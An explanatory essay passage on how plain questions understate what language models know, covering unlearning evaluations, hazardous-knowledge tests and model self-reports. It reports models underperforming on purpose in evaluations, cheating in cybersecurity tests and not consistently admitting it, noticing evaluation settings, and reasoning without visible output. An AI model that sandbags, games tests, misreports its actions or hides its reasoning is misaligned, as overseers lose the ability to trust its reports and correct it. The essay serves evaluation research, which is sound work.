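Someone who checks newly taught facts with plain questions will mostly err by concluding that the model hasn't learned a fact when it has. They may then run unnecessary training or discard a good set of documents. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, a developer who tested only the list form would have approved the training documents for the five-form model and rejected the same documents for the statement-only model.

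In the Drovanian example, more documents stating the facts are a sensible remedy for at most 30 of the 160 facts the model misses, though its score of 20% suggests that all 160 need more training. For the other 130, the developer should try practice with questions, or let the model reason.

Unlearning, the reverse task, means changing a model so that it loses particular knowledge. A wrong answer counts as success, so the score improves whenever the model fails to retrieve a fact it still holds. If the 200 facts had been targets for removal, 80% would have seemed gone when tested with plain questions, although the model still held at least 85%. This mistake can be permanent, because a developer can't take back published weights when someone finds a better prompt.

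Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six unlearning methods to three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and from the Harry Potter books. Besides questions about single facts, the researchers asked questions that take several steps, in six logical patterns. They measured

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

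so that 100% means the model lost all its accuracy and 0% means it lost none. The table shows four of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with three of the patterns.

| Method | How it works | Single fact | Chain of facts | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to find the answers improbable | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
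| Negative preference optimization | Treats the answers as examples of bad replies | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | Subtracts the weight changes that carry the knowledge | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| Attention shifting | Makes the model attend less to important words | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

After gradient ascent, the model had lost 72% of its accuracy on single facts but only a third of its accuracy on questions that required ruling out alternatives. Testing only single facts would have made the method look about twice as effective. No single question pattern is the best test for every method. Questions that required reasoning back from a false consequence revealed knowledge that two of the methods had left in the model, but they made gradient ascent look even more effective than the single-fact questions did.

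The negative figures mean that accuracy rose after unlearning. A method for removing facts can hardly have added any, so these scores must partly reflect something other than knowledge, perhaps a change in how the model guesses.

Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers without giving the models new information. Sampling the replies, instead of always taking the most probable token, recovered between 4% and 96% of the single-fact answers, with a median of about 36% over the 18 combinations of model and unlearning method. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can round away the small changes made by unlearning, recovered up to 87%. In 40 of 54 comparisons, the recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions than for single facts. The method that resisted recovery best on Llama let at most 13% of the answers return, but it also halved the model's score on a set of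 reasoning tasks.

These recovery rates would be more convincing beside those of a control model that had never learned the facts. Building one would be very expensive, since the models learned the facts in pre-training. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) had such a control, a model retrained without the material to be forgotten, and reached a different conclusion. The researchers gave their models multiple-choice questions and varied the order of the options. In one setting, the unlearned models answered 13% of the questions wrong in the original order but right in every other order. The retrained model, which had nothing to recover, did the same on 26% of the questions.

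The paper found no sign of hidden knowledge in its main experiments. A variant that shuffled the answer options during unlearning gave some evidence of it, since on one test the figure was 25% for the unlearned models and 6% for the control. Because multiple-choice questions are easy to guess, the main result doesn't refute findings that written answers can be recovered. It does mean that a model without the knowledge may also reach a recovery rate of 20%.

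Newer unlearning tests use several questions per fact instead of one. *Cascade* (2026) uses the original question, a paraphrase, an indirect request, a prompt with partial clues and an explicit attempt at extraction, then averages the results. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) is stricter and counts a fact as forgotten only if no question reveals it. One of its direct questions is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The indirect version mentions "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming the shuttle. Different language models wrote the practice and test questions so that a method could not succeed by learning one model's style.

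Counting any leak as a failure is right for dangerous knowledge, but three types of question per fact, with 15 versions of each, give a model 45 chances to guess correctly. If a model that doesn't know the fact has an independent 2% chance of guessing it on each question, it would appear to know the fact about 60% of the time. The control model therefore has to answer all 45 questions too.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge before release

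Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Direct questions tend to understate this danger, because the model may refuse to answer or need a better prompt to show what it knows, and a determined attacker will try many prompts. A developer who relies on direct questions may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

Even the answer format can change the conclusion. For its report on o3, a model released in April 2025, OpenAI used a virology test in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols by choosing one answer from a list. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the test's makers recommend a harder format, in which the model must select every correct answer.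 In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, although the two versions also had slightly different questions.

A test in which nothing dangerous comes up is weak evidence if dangerous answers are rare to begin with. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should shift belief between a riskier model and one that produces harmful answers half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. For any method of testing, the likelihood ratio after n failed attempts is

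[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

where q₁ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on the riskier model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on the safer one. Kaur's example of a good method has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. A single failure then shifts the odds ninefold, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the lower pair of rates. If a method succeeds equally often on both models, its failure is no evidence at all, however high its success rate.

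The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to asking one plain question a hundred times. q₁ is also hard to know for a fact that a model might be hiding, though an evaluator can estimate it by trying the same prompts on a model trained to conceal a similar fact.

A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to underperform in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. This is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it makes a low score less reassuring, even when the accompanying reasoning looks innocent.

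### Asking a model about its own aims or training

A model asked about its aims may deny one it has or confess to one it lacks. A false denial could lead to the model's release, while a false confession mostly wastes an investigator's time. Some models made false confessions when researchers steered them towards honesty.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes a recent test of self-report in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and rules limit how it may do so. An automated monitor searched the records for violations. All five models in the study cheated in some runs without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged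 from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. A more specific question, such as whether the model searched the internet for the solution, would at least distinguish denying the action from disagreeing about the rules.

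The models presumably still had a record of their own actions in the context when they answered. A question about aims learned in training is harder because the model has to answer from its weights, and it may never have learned a description of those aims. A model's "no" when asked whether it has an aim is therefore weak evidence that it lacks one.

Instead of asking a model about itself, evaluators can watch what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. This avoids relying on the model's account of itself, but the model may notice that the situation is artificial. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they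 might be in an evaluation. Across the models, the rate ranged from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but from 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. A direct question about hidden aims is presumably one of the easiest tests for a model to recognise.

### When plain questions are the right test

Direct questions make sense when the concern is normal use. Most people who want the capital of Drovania will ask for it, and a fact that appears only after an elaborate prompt is of no use to them. AISI took this approach in RealityTest, a benchmark released in June 2026 that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It uses the ways real users raise the subject, in five languages and in both text and speech.

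Simple tests can also be strong evidence about common problems. Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks, and calculates that if a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. With 520 prompts and the same two rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The calculation depends on the test prompts resembling what users ask.

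Direct questions also take less work. Asking one plain question about each of the 200 Drovanian facts takes 200 answers. Using five request forms with ten samples each, and repeating them on a control model, takes 20,000 answers, and someone has to check the grading.

Plain questions are also easier to standardise. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses measuring what models can do without written reasoning, and objects that there is no clear standard way to elicit it. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or may have it but not have used it. Two teams that work equally hard on their prompts could reach different scores for the same model, whereas anyone can repeat a fixed list of questions. But identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, as the virology test shows, and rewording the questions can change a ranking.

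Normal use is also changing, as many people now use models that reason before they reply. For them, the relevant score in the Drovanian example is 90 out of 200, or 45%, rather than 20%.

The difference between those two scores may not hold for newer models. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study published the month before, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, links this ability to improvements in pre-training. Neither result is about recalling fine-tuned facts, but a model that can do more before it writes anything may need less help from written reasoning. Evaluators should therefore measure the difference again for each new model instead of using an old figure to correct scores from plain questions.

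### Do evaluators say how hard they tried?

Evaluation reports describe methods and access in more detail than the amount of elicitation effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. AISI's official guidance, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, warns that simple queries can seriously underestimate a model. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have. Its checklist covers establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing test data from leaking into development, and trying a wide range of prompts, including ones that make the model reason. AISI's teams share negative results as well as positive ones.

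Companies have made similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to fine-tune models, optimise prompts and connect tools, using resources comparable to those of the attackers it has in mind. The assessment gives the company 75% for justifying its elicitation effort and calls for more detail on what resources those attackers would have and how much computation would go into fine-tuning.

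The published results were less complete than promised. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report. No report gave full details of the elicitation or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The three were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, and developers' reporting may have improved since.

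OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the claim that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. That claim depends on how thoroughly Anthropic tested both models.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, was unusually open about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR lists what OpenAI provided, including the model's raw reasoning and a version described as "railfree". It estimated the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR calls none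 of these figures robust. Reporting only one would have made the result look far more certain. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

Restricted access can limit a test in ways that don't show in its score. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

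### What a report should state

- The prompts tried, in full, including system prompts, worked examples and the prompts that failed, and whether the model could reason first.
- The number of samples per prompt, the temperature and the length limit, and whether the score is an average, the best prompt or any success.
- The controls, with their results on the same prompts and the same number of attempts, and how the method performed on a model known to hide a similar fact.
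- The access: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, whether the evaluators could start the model's reply or see its reasoning, probabilities and weights, and who could block publication.
- The claim that a negative result supports. For example: "With thinking off, the model never named Pelsk in ten replies to each of five plain questions. We did not test other request forms, and do not conclude that the model lacks the fact."
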